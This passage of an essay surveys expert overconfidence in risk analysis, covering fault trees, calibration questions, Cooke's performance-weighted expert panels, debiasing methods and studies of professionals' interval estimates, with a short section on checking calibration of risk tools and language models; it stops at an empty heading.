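# Overconfident experts, reliance on their judgement, and what both imply for taking risk advice from machines

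## Background: expert judgement in risk analysis and three ways it can mislead

Risk analysis means working out, before making a decision, what harm could follow from it and how likely that harm is. Engineers use it for reactors, dams and spacecraft, and courts, hospitals and child-protection agencies use versions of it for individual people. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced it to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each set of answers forms a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole list of triplets. They disliked the popular shorthand "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products are equal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still explains risk through nearly the same three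 questions in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024).

Analysts can estimate the risks of old and common hazards, such as car crashes, mostly from long statistical records. A new type of reactor has no such record. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) pointed out in *Facts vs. Fears* that analysts of new hazards rely on theoretical models, which look objective but still contain a great deal of judgement. Someone has to decide how to structure the problem, which consequences to count and how much each branch of the model matters. Clemen and Winkler (1999) similarly explain in *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* that analysts consult experts because hard data are scarce on many of the uncertainties that matter.

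An expert can put the chance of a failure at one in a thousand even when nobody has watched a thousand trials. Kaplan and Garrick explain what such a number means with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. If someone draws one blindfold, you have some degree of confidence that its number will be 632 or lower. They call that state of confidence "probability 0.632" and use the same scale for events that happen once or never. The expert would then be about as surprised by the failure as by the draw of coupon number 1. Because probability in this sense describes a state of knowledge, it is useful where data are missing, but an expert can also be surer than her knowledge warrants.

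### A small fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a feared event down into its causes. The analyst starts from the unwanted outcome, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the top event, and steps backward to whatever could bring it about. Take an invented case, a tank of chemicals that has to stay cool. In any one year it overheats if either of these things happens:

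- the main cooling pump fails (probability 0.1) and the backup pump does not take over (0.02);
- an operator shuts the cooling valve by mistake and nobody notices in time (0.001).

The probability that both pumps fail is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Adding the valve error gives about 0.003, or one overheated tank in roughly 330 years.

The figure for the main pump may come from the plant's maintenance log and the figure for the backup from the manufacturer's tests, but the valve figure is an opinion. Analysts of human error have methods for estimating it, which according to the NRC take account of training, procedures and the conditions the operator is likely to face, but someone still has to turn those factors into a number.

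Judgement also enters where it is harder to see. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, find it at three points in a model of uncertainty: when people define the events, when they give the probabilities, and when they combine the answers of several experts. In this tree, for example, somebody chose the branches and left out a blocked pipe. Kaplan and Garrick suggest an extra category, "other", for scenarios nobody has thought of. This makes the list logically complete, but somebody has to judge the probability of that category too. The multiplication is also only right if the pumps fail independently of each other. If both run off one power supply, which fails with probability 0.005 a year, the chance of overheating goes from 0.003 to about 0.008, even though the estimate for each pump is unchanged.

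Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that analysts build formal models partly to correct human bias, yet the inputs to those models come from humans.

### Calibration, and three meanings of overconfidence

The analyst can check how far to trust the expert who supplied the 0.001 by asking her ten calibration questions. These are questions from her own field whose answers the analyst knows or soon will, such as how many valve errors a group of similar plants reported last year. For each one she gives a 90% interval, a range that she believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Her hit rate is the share of ranges that do contain it. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. If she is well calibrated, about nine of the ten ranges should contain the true value. If only five do, she is overconfident.

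A ten-question test can expose gross overconfidence but will often miss the mild kind. A perfectly calibrated expert would score seven or fewer about 7% of the time by chance, and five or fewer only about once in 600 tests, assuming that her misses are unrelated to one another.

An expert can also achieve a good hit rate without knowing much. Someone could answer nine questions with "between zero and a trillion", answer the tenth with a range so narrow that it misses, and score exactly 90%. For this reason Roger Cooke, who pioneered scored panels of experts, marks them on how informative their ranges are as well as on calibration. Calibration has the same weakness for single probabilities. About one in five of the cases a forecaster gives a 20% chance should come true, but a forecaster who gives every case the average rate will pass that test without showing which cases to worry about.

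*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of "overconfidence" in psychology, using a ten-item quiz as an example. A student overestimates his performance if he thinks he got five answers right when he got three, and overplaces himself if he thinks he came top when half the class beat him. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate. In the paper's example, 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, but 20 of them scored above five. Those students are too sure that they did badly, so a person can be overprecise while also being too modest about their performance.

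Lumping these together causes confusion because the first two tend to move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they pull both guesses toward what they expected beforehand, and the guess about others further. Suppose a student expected five out of ten on a quiz, but it turns out easy and everybody gets nine. She might guess eight for herself and seven for the rest, so she underestimates her score but overplaces herself. After a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their scores and underplace themselves. The statement that "experts are overconfident" could therefore refer to different errors, and a finding about one is poor evidence for another.

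Overprecision is the sense that matters most for risk analysis. The analyst asking about valves needs a range or a probability, so the expert's opinion of their own talent hardly matters. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, describe overprecision as putting too much probability near a favoured answer, given how accurate the person is. Moore and Healy report that when people give 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile, the intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. From here on, "overconfidence" means overprecision unless otherwise stated.

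One common kind of test measures overestimation and overprecision together. Researchers ask whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure the person is of the answer. Being too sure of that one answer is both, as Moore and Healy point out, so no analysis of the responses can separate them. Asking people for intervals for numerical quantities avoids the problem.

### Narrow ranges, shared errors and reliance

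In the tank example, suppose the safety rules allow at most a 0.005 chance of overheating per year. The expert gives a 90% interval of 0.0005 to 0.002 for the valve error. Adding the pumps' 0.002 gives a total of 0.0025 to 0.004, so the plant passes comfortably. But if she is overconfident, and an interval that reflected her actual knowledge would have been 0.0001 to 0.01, the total runs from about 0.002 to 0.012, and the upper end is more than twice the limit. Her best guess is 0.001 in both cases. A decision-maker who sees only the narrow range won't know that the chance of overheating could exceed the limit.

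One remedy for expert error is to ask more people. If five experts make unrelated mistakes, their high and low guesses partly cancel, and the average beats most of the individuals. But if all five trained at the same firm and learned about valve errors from the same accident report, their mistakes will tend to run the same way. Averaging does not remove the error they share, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The philosopher Zach Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that when one could have predicted with certainty that any number of thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of them holding it alone. Yet most mathematical methods for combining judgements assume that the experts are independent, which Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, calls unlikely in practice.

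Advisers have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong in the same direction or on the same cases. One measure of the damage is the effective number of experts, which is the number of independent experts whose average would be as accurate as the group's. This problem is separate from narrow ranges. For example, five experts might each get a good score of nine out of ten on the calibration questions and all miss the same one.

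The person who receives the advice can also make mistakes. Reliance is how far a decision-maker's choice follows the advice given. A plant manager who acts on a wrong figure over-relies on it, and one who rejects a right figure under-relies. Neither error is necessarily the expert's fault. An expert can give an honest, wide range, and the manager may copy only the midpoint into a spreadsheet and forget the rest. The three problems probably make one another worse, since a narrow range or a unanimous panel might persuade a manager to stop asking questions. This is a conjecture that experiments have to test.

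In the risk literature, "dependence" usually means a statistical link between judgements. Wilson applies it to links between experts and also between the several judgements of one expert. The risk analyst Vicki Bier's 2004 paper in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, "Implications of the research on expert overconfidence and dependence", almost certainly uses the word for links between experts, so its title pairs narrow ranges with shared errors. A reader from outside the field could easily expect the paper to be about people who depend on experts. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2016) use "dependence" for links between the uncertain quantities themselves, as with two pumps on one power supply. Strigini uses the everyday meaning in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, which describes "dependence on judgement" where decision-makers have little else to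 go on. The terms "correlated errors" and "reliance" distinguish the two main meanings.

### The same questions for a machine

Calibration can be checked for a machine as well as for a human expert, because the check compares a stated number with what happened, whether or not the number expresses a belief. An analyst can ask a language model the same ten questions about valves, request 90% intervals and count how many contain the true value. Much of the software in use is simpler than a language model. A risk tool estimates the chance of a bad outcome, such as reoffending, disease or harm to a child, and often gives a single score with no range. The analyst then has to compare the scores with outcomes, for example by checking whether about a fifth of the people scored at 20% went on to reoffend.

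Shared error may well be a bigger problem with machines than with human experts. Two models that learned from much the same text could get the same questions wrong, so a second model's agreement may add little. A single tool used across a country repeats its mistake in every office, whereas a hundred human assessors would make somewhat different ones. If the tool learned from records that earlier reviewers wrote, it can also share errors with its reviewer, the person who sees the output and may accept or override it. Psychologists call over-reliance on an automated aid "automation bias", which includes both acting on the aid's wrong advice and missing what it failed to flag.

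The parallel between human experts and models has limits. Developers can score a model on thousands of questions in an afternoon, far more than a human panel would agree to answer. But a good record may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy after an update, and the training data may have included the test answers.

Scored questions have a deeper weakness, for people and machines alike, because they need known answers and analysts turn to experts exactly where answers are missing. An expert's hit rate on last year's valve reports may not carry over to an accident that has never happened, though assuming that it does is more reasonable than assuming that the expert is well calibrated. The choice of questions also matters, because a test full of trick questions can make almost anybody look overconfident. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, cites research in which overconfidence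 appeared on questions that experimenters had picked and almost disappeared on questions drawn at random from a defined field.

Checking old risk assessments against events avoids this problem, but it takes a long time. If the tank's true risk of overheating is 0.003 a year, it will run for a hundred years without overheating about 74% of the time. If the true risk is four times higher, it will still do so about 30% of the time, so a century without overheating is weak evidence for the lower figure. Accidents are more informative, but investigators revisit assessments of dams that burst far more often than assessments of dams that held, so the published cases are a skewed sample.

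Mathematics can show exactly how much a given correlation between errors reduces accuracy, but only data can show how large the correlation is. The best evidence on what makes people rely on an adviser comes from experiments, because an experimenter can vary the adviser's confidence and hold everything else fixed. However, the participants often have little at stake and no previous experience with the adviser. Studies of risk tools in real use involve real stakes and experienced users, but they tend to lack a right answer to compare decisions against. For example, a judge who detains a defendant because of a high risk score never finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

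## Scored records of expert panels

Since about 1990, Roger Cooke and his colleagues at Delft University of Technology have scored working experts on calibration questions, asked alongside the questions their clients wanted answered. The experts estimated such things as the spread of radioactive material, the failure of gas pipelines and the behaviour of volcanoes. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 of these panels and sets out the scoring method, which Cooke calls the classical model because it borrows from classical hypothesis testing.

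### From ten answers to a weight

For each quantity, the expert gives three values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The outer two form a 90% interval. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, and over many questions the true values should fall into those bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, each answer ten questions about valve errors. Three of the true values lie below Anna's ranges, two in the lower part of them, two in the upper part and three above. Her observed shares are s = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). Ben's bins hold 1, 4, 4 and 1, so his shares are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The analyst measures the gap between s and p with a quantity called relative information:

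I(s|p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The quantity I(s|p) is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. It is 0.75 for Anna and 0.044 for Ben. The statistic 2N·I(s|p), where N is the number of questions, is 15.0 for Anna and 0.89 for Ben.

If an expert's values describe her uncertainty correctly and the questions are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the chance that such an expert would get a statistic at least as large as the one observed. Anna scores about 0.002 and Ben about 0.83.

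The second score measures information and is higher for narrower ranges. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the whole plausible scale, which runs a little beyond the lowest and highest values anyone on the panel gave. For each bin, the analyst multiplies the expert's probability by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the bin's share of the scale, then adds up the results. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100 on every question, and Anna typically answers 40, 50 and 60 while Ben answers 20, 50 and 80. Anna gets 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.1) + 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.4) = 1.15, and Ben gets 0.23.

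| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| Chi-square statistic | 15.0 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy score | 0.0018 | 0.83 |
| Information score | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Product | 0.0021 | 0.19 |

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Anna's information score is five times Ben's, but his weight is about 90 times hers because his accuracy score is so much higher. Cooke intended accuracy to count for more than information. Accuracy scores on one panel often differ by several orders of magnitude and information scores only by small factors, so information scores matter mostly when experts are about equally accurate.

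Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of scores on the calibration questions. The cutoff also ensures that an expert who answers many questions maximises her expected weight only by stating what she really believes.

The accuracy score depends on where the true values fall within an expert's ranges, as well as on how many fall inside them. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, but always in the upper half, scores about 0.001, because she guesses too low every time. A low score can therefore come from bias as well as from narrow ranges. With so few questions, the score also changes in large steps. Ben's eight hits earn 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions, while nine hits earn at most 0.68 and ten at most 0.55. Rongen, Nane and colleagues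 point out in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) that a perfect score of 1 is possible only when the number of questions is a multiple of 20.

### How the experts scored

The 521 experts on the 45 panels in the 2008 review gave 67,001 estimates. Most of these can't be scored because they answer the clients' own questions, to which nobody knows the true answers. In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) analysed the part of the data with known answers, roughly five thousand 90% intervals. They found that overconfidence differed significantly between panels, between experts on the same panel and between questions, though they suspected that much of the difference between questions was noise.

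Lin and Wang (2009), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, measured overconfidence in 4,562 intervals from 203 experts on 27 panels. On average, the intervals were 0.54 times as wide as they needed to be to match the experts' actual errors. If the errors followed a normal curve, 90% intervals that narrow would contain the truth about 63% of the time. This conversion is rough, and a few questions with very large numbers can dominate the width ratio. But a second measure that avoids this weakness also showed overconfidence on most panels.

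Panels varied widely around the average. Some gave ranges about a fifth as wide as they needed to be. Others, including those on option prices, office rents and the temperature of buildings, came close to the right width, and a panel on the safety of composite materials was slightly underconfident. Nearly every panel had a few experts with almost perfect calibration.

The newer data come from better-funded and more uniform studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 panels from after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts score below 0.05, which fails the accuracy test at the 5% level. Rongen and colleagues put the share who pass at 27%.

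This is a poor result on a lenient test. A perfectly calibrated expert answering ten questions would fail only about 3% of the time, and an expert whose ranges contain just six of the ten true values can still pass if her misses fall on both sides, some above her ranges and some below. Some of the failures surely reflect bias rather than narrow ranges, but when Rongen and colleagues plotted all 6,864 scored estimates, far too many true values lay in the tails, a sign of overconfidence. Rongen's team also tried four alternative tests, and between 17% and 62% of the experts passed, depending on the test and on how the analysts filled in the curve between an expert's three values. The most forgiving alternatives are the least sensitive to misses in the tails.

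Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that, on 33 of these newer panels, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. This ratio exaggerates the difference in knowledge because the score drops very fast as misses accumulate, but a client who picks one expert by reputation is still taking a large risk.

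### Why averaging the limits of ranges misleads

Cooke and colleagues use a simple example to show how averaging experts' intervals can hide their disagreement. Suppose one expert's 90% interval is [0, 1] and another's is [10, 11]. The obvious way to combine them, averaging the lower limits and then the upper limits, gives [5, 6]. This interval covers only values that both experts consider very unlikely, and it is as narrow as either expert's, even though their disagreement ought to make the client less certain.

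The classical model averages probabilities instead. For each possible value, the analyst takes a weighted average of the probability densities that the experts assigned to it. With equal weights, the combined 90% interval in this example runs from just above 0 to just below 11. The width of that range reflects the fact that one of the two experts must be badly wrong.

Averaging the limits of experts' ranges performs badly in practice. In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the averaged ranges failed the accuracy test at the 5% level 18 times, compared with seven times for the best single expert. The method still has defenders, including Lichtendahl and two co-authors, who recommended it in 2013, and many analysts use it without realising that they have chosen a method.

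How the experts' judgements are combined matters even for a client who only wants a best guess. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, probably because a few very high guesses pulled it up, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combination, and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weighted one. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them into one distribution. Weighting the experts by performance added a further 13% or so.

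### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weighting looks very good on the questions used to set the weights. In 27 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, it scored higher than both equal weighting and the best single expert. In another 15 panels it gave all the weight to one person, so it tied with the best expert. Equal weighting scored highest in one panel. Rongen and colleagues found that performance weights also did better on the newer panels by four of their five accuracy measures. The fifth measure rewards ranges that are too wide.

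In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that a method can be expected to do well on the same ten questions that analysts used to tune it. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the removed question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and a colleague repeated the test on more panels and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 panels, then no significant difference across 40.

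Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Colson and Cooke explain why with the example of a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two have done equally well, and their weighted average is 0.5. If one tail is removed, the first expert looks four times as good as the second on the remaining tosses, so the average moves to 0.68 for heads and 0.32 for the missing tail. Removing a head lowers the probability of heads by the same amount. Experts who did badly on the missing question always gain weight before the combined forecast is tested on it. Over ten tosses, the penalty multiplies to a factor of about 100.

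The argument is sound, and later tests hold back more questions at once. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of each panel's questions, tested them on the other 20% and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of 33 panels. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 panels, and performance weighting scored higher in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur less than once in five million times.

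Performance weighting wins the test because it gives narrower ranges. The test score multiplies accuracy by information, as the weights do. On accuracy alone performance weighting does worse, averaging 0.43 on the held-back questions against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5, so neither score is a cause for alarm, and test sets of two or three questions can't measure accuracy finely. A client who wants usable ranges and can tolerate a small loss of accuracy should therefore prefer performance weights. A client who mainly fears overconfidence has much less reason to, because equal weighting already reduces it a good deal by spreading the probability over everyone's ranges.

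The advantage also depends on having at least one good expert on the panel. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting roughly doubled the product of the scores where one expert received all the weight, and multiplied it by 1.4 in other cases. Weighting can't help when every expert on the panel is poor. Four experts on how radioactive material moves through soil answered 31 calibration questions, and all of them scored near zero, as did every combination of them. Cooke and Goossens attributed this to a small panel and bad luck, though a mistake shared by all four would have produced the same result.

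Cooke developed the method and wrote or co-wrote most of the favourable tests, which is a reason for some caution. But he has made the data public, and his critics have used them.

### Few questions, unstable weights and doubtful relevance

Most panels answer about ten calibration questions, because good questions are hard to find and experts get tired. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) calculated in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* that showing an expert is well calibrated, within a margin of five percentage points, would take far more questions than any real panel could manage.

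Lin and Wang doubt that calibration questions help much in choosing experts. Lin and Bier had counted each expert's range as a hit or a miss, and on that measure experts differed more than questions did. Lin and Wang instead compared the true value's distance from the middle of the range with the distance that the range's width implied, and took the logarithm of the ratio. On this measure, the variance between experts was 0.24, less than the 0.34 between questions, and neither explained a further 1.27.

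That may be too pessimistic. If errors follow a normal curve, luck alone gives even a perfectly calibrated expert a variance of about 1.23 on this measure, so nearly all of the remaining variance is unavoidable. Averaging over ten questions cuts that remaining variance to about 0.13, roughly half the variance between experts. Differences between questions matter less because everyone on a panel answers the same ones. Ten questions should therefore separate the better experts from the worse ones moderately well, but not reliably.

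A test by Cooke and colleagues supports the view that differences in accuracy between experts are not just noise. For each of the 49 panels, they shuffled the answers to each question among the members 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mix of the real experts' answers. If the differences were just noise, shuffling would have no effect. In 20 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. By chance, this would happen in only two or three. They estimate that the experts may be interchangeable on about a fifth of panels.

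Experts do differ, but the weights on a particular panel can still be unstable. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Across the 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out. A client of such a panel has good reason to believe that performance weighting (PW) works in general, but little reason to trust the particular expert it picked. Cooke and his co-authors concede that their tests validate the method and "not a specific PW combination".

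The harder objection is that performance on calibration questions may not carry over to the questions of interest, since all of these tests only check whether performance on some calibration questions predicts performance on others. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that if differences between experts did not persist beyond the calibration questions, this would "cast a long shadow" over performance weighting. They cite evidence that scores on general-knowledge questions do not predict scores in an expert's own field, so analysts at least have to write calibration questions in that field.

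In one study, an investment firm was able to check its experts' forecasts against actual rents a year later. The firm asked three portfolio managers and two risk analysts about future rents for its own properties, and used 16 published office rents in Dutch cities as calibration questions. The risk analyst with the narrowest ranges had the worst accuracy score, 0.00006. One portfolio manager scored 0.33 and received all the weight in the performance-weighted combination. Over all 31 rents, that combination had an accuracy score of 0.82, and the equal-weighted one 0.005. This isn't a clean test, because the 31 include the rents used to set the weights. The calibration questions were also about as close to the firm's real question as such questions can get, whereas an analyst estimating the chance of a reactor accident has nothing comparable. Even so, for eight of the 16 questions, leaving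 out just that question changed the combined forecast by about as much as the experts differed from one another.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, review the field and find that little is known about what makes a good calibration question. Equal weights often do quite well, they note, and whether performance weighting is worth the effort remains an open question. They still favour asking calibration questions, because without them an analyst has almost no way to check a combined forecast, however the experts are weighted. This seems right, though it supports asking the questions more than it supports using the answers to weight the experts.

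### Widening the ranges afterwards

The classical model chooses between experts without adjusting their ranges. If experts' ranges are consistently about half as wide as they should be, an analyst could also widen them. Alexander Shlyakhter proposed this in 1994. He estimated an "inflation factor" from past errors and applied the same factor to every expert.

Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, use each expert's own record to correct that expert's estimates. Their model estimates how far to shift the middle value and, separately, how far to stretch the distances from it to the lower and upper limits. They tried it on an expert from one of Cooke's panels who had estimated how many radar-tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years. Eighteen of the true values fell outside his 90% intervals, when two or three should have. According to the model, his middle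 values were about 2.5 times too high, and his upper limits were about an eighth as far from the middle as they should have been.

For the following year, this expert gave a range of 572 to 865, which the model widened to 2 to 1,490. The new range is more realistic, but it is wider than the whole 26-year record, which ran from 12 to 823. An analyst using only the record would have given a narrower range. The need for such a large correction mostly shows that the expert had nothing to add to the record.

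The same model can correct a newcomer's range without any record of her past answers, on the assumption that she resembles the rest of the panel. If she answered 400 to 500, the model would widen her range to 38 to 1,202. This could be unfair to her, given how much experts on one panel differ. Performance weighting, by contrast, doesn't help a panel with no good experts, so Lin and Wang suggest widening the ranges in that case.

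The statistician Leonard Savage objected to all such corrections. He wrote in 1971 that if an expert suspects the analyst will adjust her answers, the two may be "on the escalator to perdition". She could narrow her ranges to cancel the expected widening, the analyst could widen them further, and soon her numbers would no longer reflect what she believes. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong answer, though they think most experts would welcome the correction.

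## Tests of professionals' confidence and of ways to correct it

Cooke's panels are small, and their organisers seldom test a remedy for overconfidence by trying it on only half the members. Other researchers have tested larger numbers of professionals, compared them with people who know less, and run experiments on ways to reduce their overconfidence.

### Two thousand security officials

The largest of these tests comes from national security. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges in North America and Europe. Participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries and made 63,130 judgements.

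Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements were about the present, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts. Of the statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true, 58% were true. When officials were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups were overconfident, and the forecasts were worse than the judgements about the present. A group of 775 people recruited online took one of the surveys and did about as badly as the officials.

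Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250.

The officials did have some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. When they answered in numbers, 57% of the statements they rated at 90% were true. Answering 90% to all of these gives a score of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354, where lower is better. Answering 57% gives 0.245, and answering 50% gives 0.250. On these statements, their knowledge could have improved their score by 0.005, but their excess certainty worsened it by 0.109. Across the whole survey, 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been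 less certain of every answer.

Part of the error comes from a different bias, as people seem to lean toward believing whatever statement they are shown. For 280 questions, half of the officials judged a claim, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half judged the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. This bias makes the figures for "90%" statements look worse than those for "10%" statements. Tests of this kind also mix overestimation with overprecision, as the absinthe question does.

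The study included a randomised trial of a warning about overconfidence. Before starting, 689 officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. Another 643 went straight to the questions. The warned group averaged 0.274 and the other group 0.291 (lower is better), a difference of about 6%, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Friedman attributes 91% of the gain to greater caution. That is a good result for two minutes of reading, but the warned officials still did worse on average than someone who answers 50% every time. They also answered within minutes of reading the warning, so the trial didn't test whether the effect lasts.

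The respondents answered a survey quickly, without research or colleagues, and their answers had no consequences. Results from real intelligence work are more mixed. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident, while two smaller American studies found overconfidence on some subjects or in some periods. Analysts who write reports have time and editors, and they may fear blame for a confident mistake. Friedman replies that first impressions shape later analysis and that leaders often act on them, as the Bush administration did when it assumed that stabilising Iraq would be easy. This is a fair point about leaders, but the 58% is still not a measure of the accuracy of finished intelligence reports.

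### What expertise adds

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) compared 43 information technology (IT) professionals with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Both groups gave 90% ranges for 20 quantities about the IT industry and 20 about the university. Because each group was expert on one set of questions and novice on the other, differences in age or education could not be mistaken for effects of expertise.

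On questions that asked for a percentage, experts had a hit rate of 44% and novices 41%, a difference that chance could explain. The experts' ranges were better centred but also narrower, and the two effects on their hit rate roughly cancelled out. On questions that asked for a quantity, experts did somewhat better, at 43% against 36%. Their ranges were again better centred, but no narrower. McKenzie and his co-authors suspect that the students could not make their ranges wide enough for the IT questions, where the average answer was over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions.

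Earlier tests of professionals gave similar results. In 1992 Russo and Schoemaker reported that 90% and 95% ranges from people in advertising, oil and money management contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. Önkal and colleagues found in 2003 that currency experts predicted exchange rates better than well-informed novices, but both groups' 90% ranges contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time. Auditors did far better in a 1982 study, where their 98% ranges contained 93% of the account balances. But the researchers had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so the auditors' expertise may not explain the result.

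Expertise helped a good deal more in forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople for four forecasts for the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Each person gave ranges meant to have a 75% chance of containing the answer, so on average three of the four should have contained it. The average was 1.8 for the experts and 0.5 for the laypeople. Laypeople in the top quarter on a numeracy test averaged only 0.7.

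| | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | about 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | about 4.6 |

The experts were volunteers from social media, not the people who advised the government, and three of the four outcomes are estimates. All four questions are about one epidemic. Anyone who underestimated its spread would probably miss both deaths and infections, so the questions amount to fewer than four separate tests. The gap between the groups is still large, and it fits the IT result. Expertise seems to raise the hit rate most when outsiders don't know the rough size of the answer.

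An expert's best guess is therefore usually worth having, but her range may be no more trustworthy than a novice's. Clients seem not to know this. McKenzie and colleagues described their percentage questions to another 136 students, who expected novices' ranges to contain the right answer 48% of the time, which was close to the true figure. The students expected experts' ranges to contain it 75% of the time, but the true figure was 44%.

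### Who is well calibrated

Some professionals' confidence matches their accuracy. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. In 1987 Gideon Keren asked bridge players to estimate the chance that the side that won the bidding would take the number of tricks it had promised. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, and amateurs were overconfident.

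Forecasters and bridge players make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites the studies of both groups as evidence that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence. But it also warns that such feedback is rare and that some kinds of experience raise confidence without raising accuracy. Police officers, for example, grow more confident over the years that they can spot a liar.

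George Wright, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe used this idea to explain when to trust experts' judgements of risk. The questions must resemble the expert's normal work, and the work must be "learnable", meaning that the expert sees many similar cases and gets prompt, usable feedback on them. In 2002 they asked life-insurance underwriters and students how often people die of various causes. The underwriters did only slightly better than the students, and both groups overestimated the chances of death. Underwriters judge mortality risks for a living, but a client may die decades after the decision, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

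The account explains the other results fairly well. IT professionals don't normally estimate industry statistics, and Friedman reports that the idea of scoring their judgements was new to every group of officials. The account would also predict that an engineer assessing the chance of a reactor accident would be poorly calibrated, since she may never see one.

The account is weakened by how easy it is to call a job learnable after finding that the people who do it are well calibrated. Weather forecasters differ from underwriters in other ways, such as having good computer models and long records of how often it rains in a given month. Only an experiment that gave feedback to some professionals and withheld it from others could isolate its effect.

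### Why the ranges are too narrow

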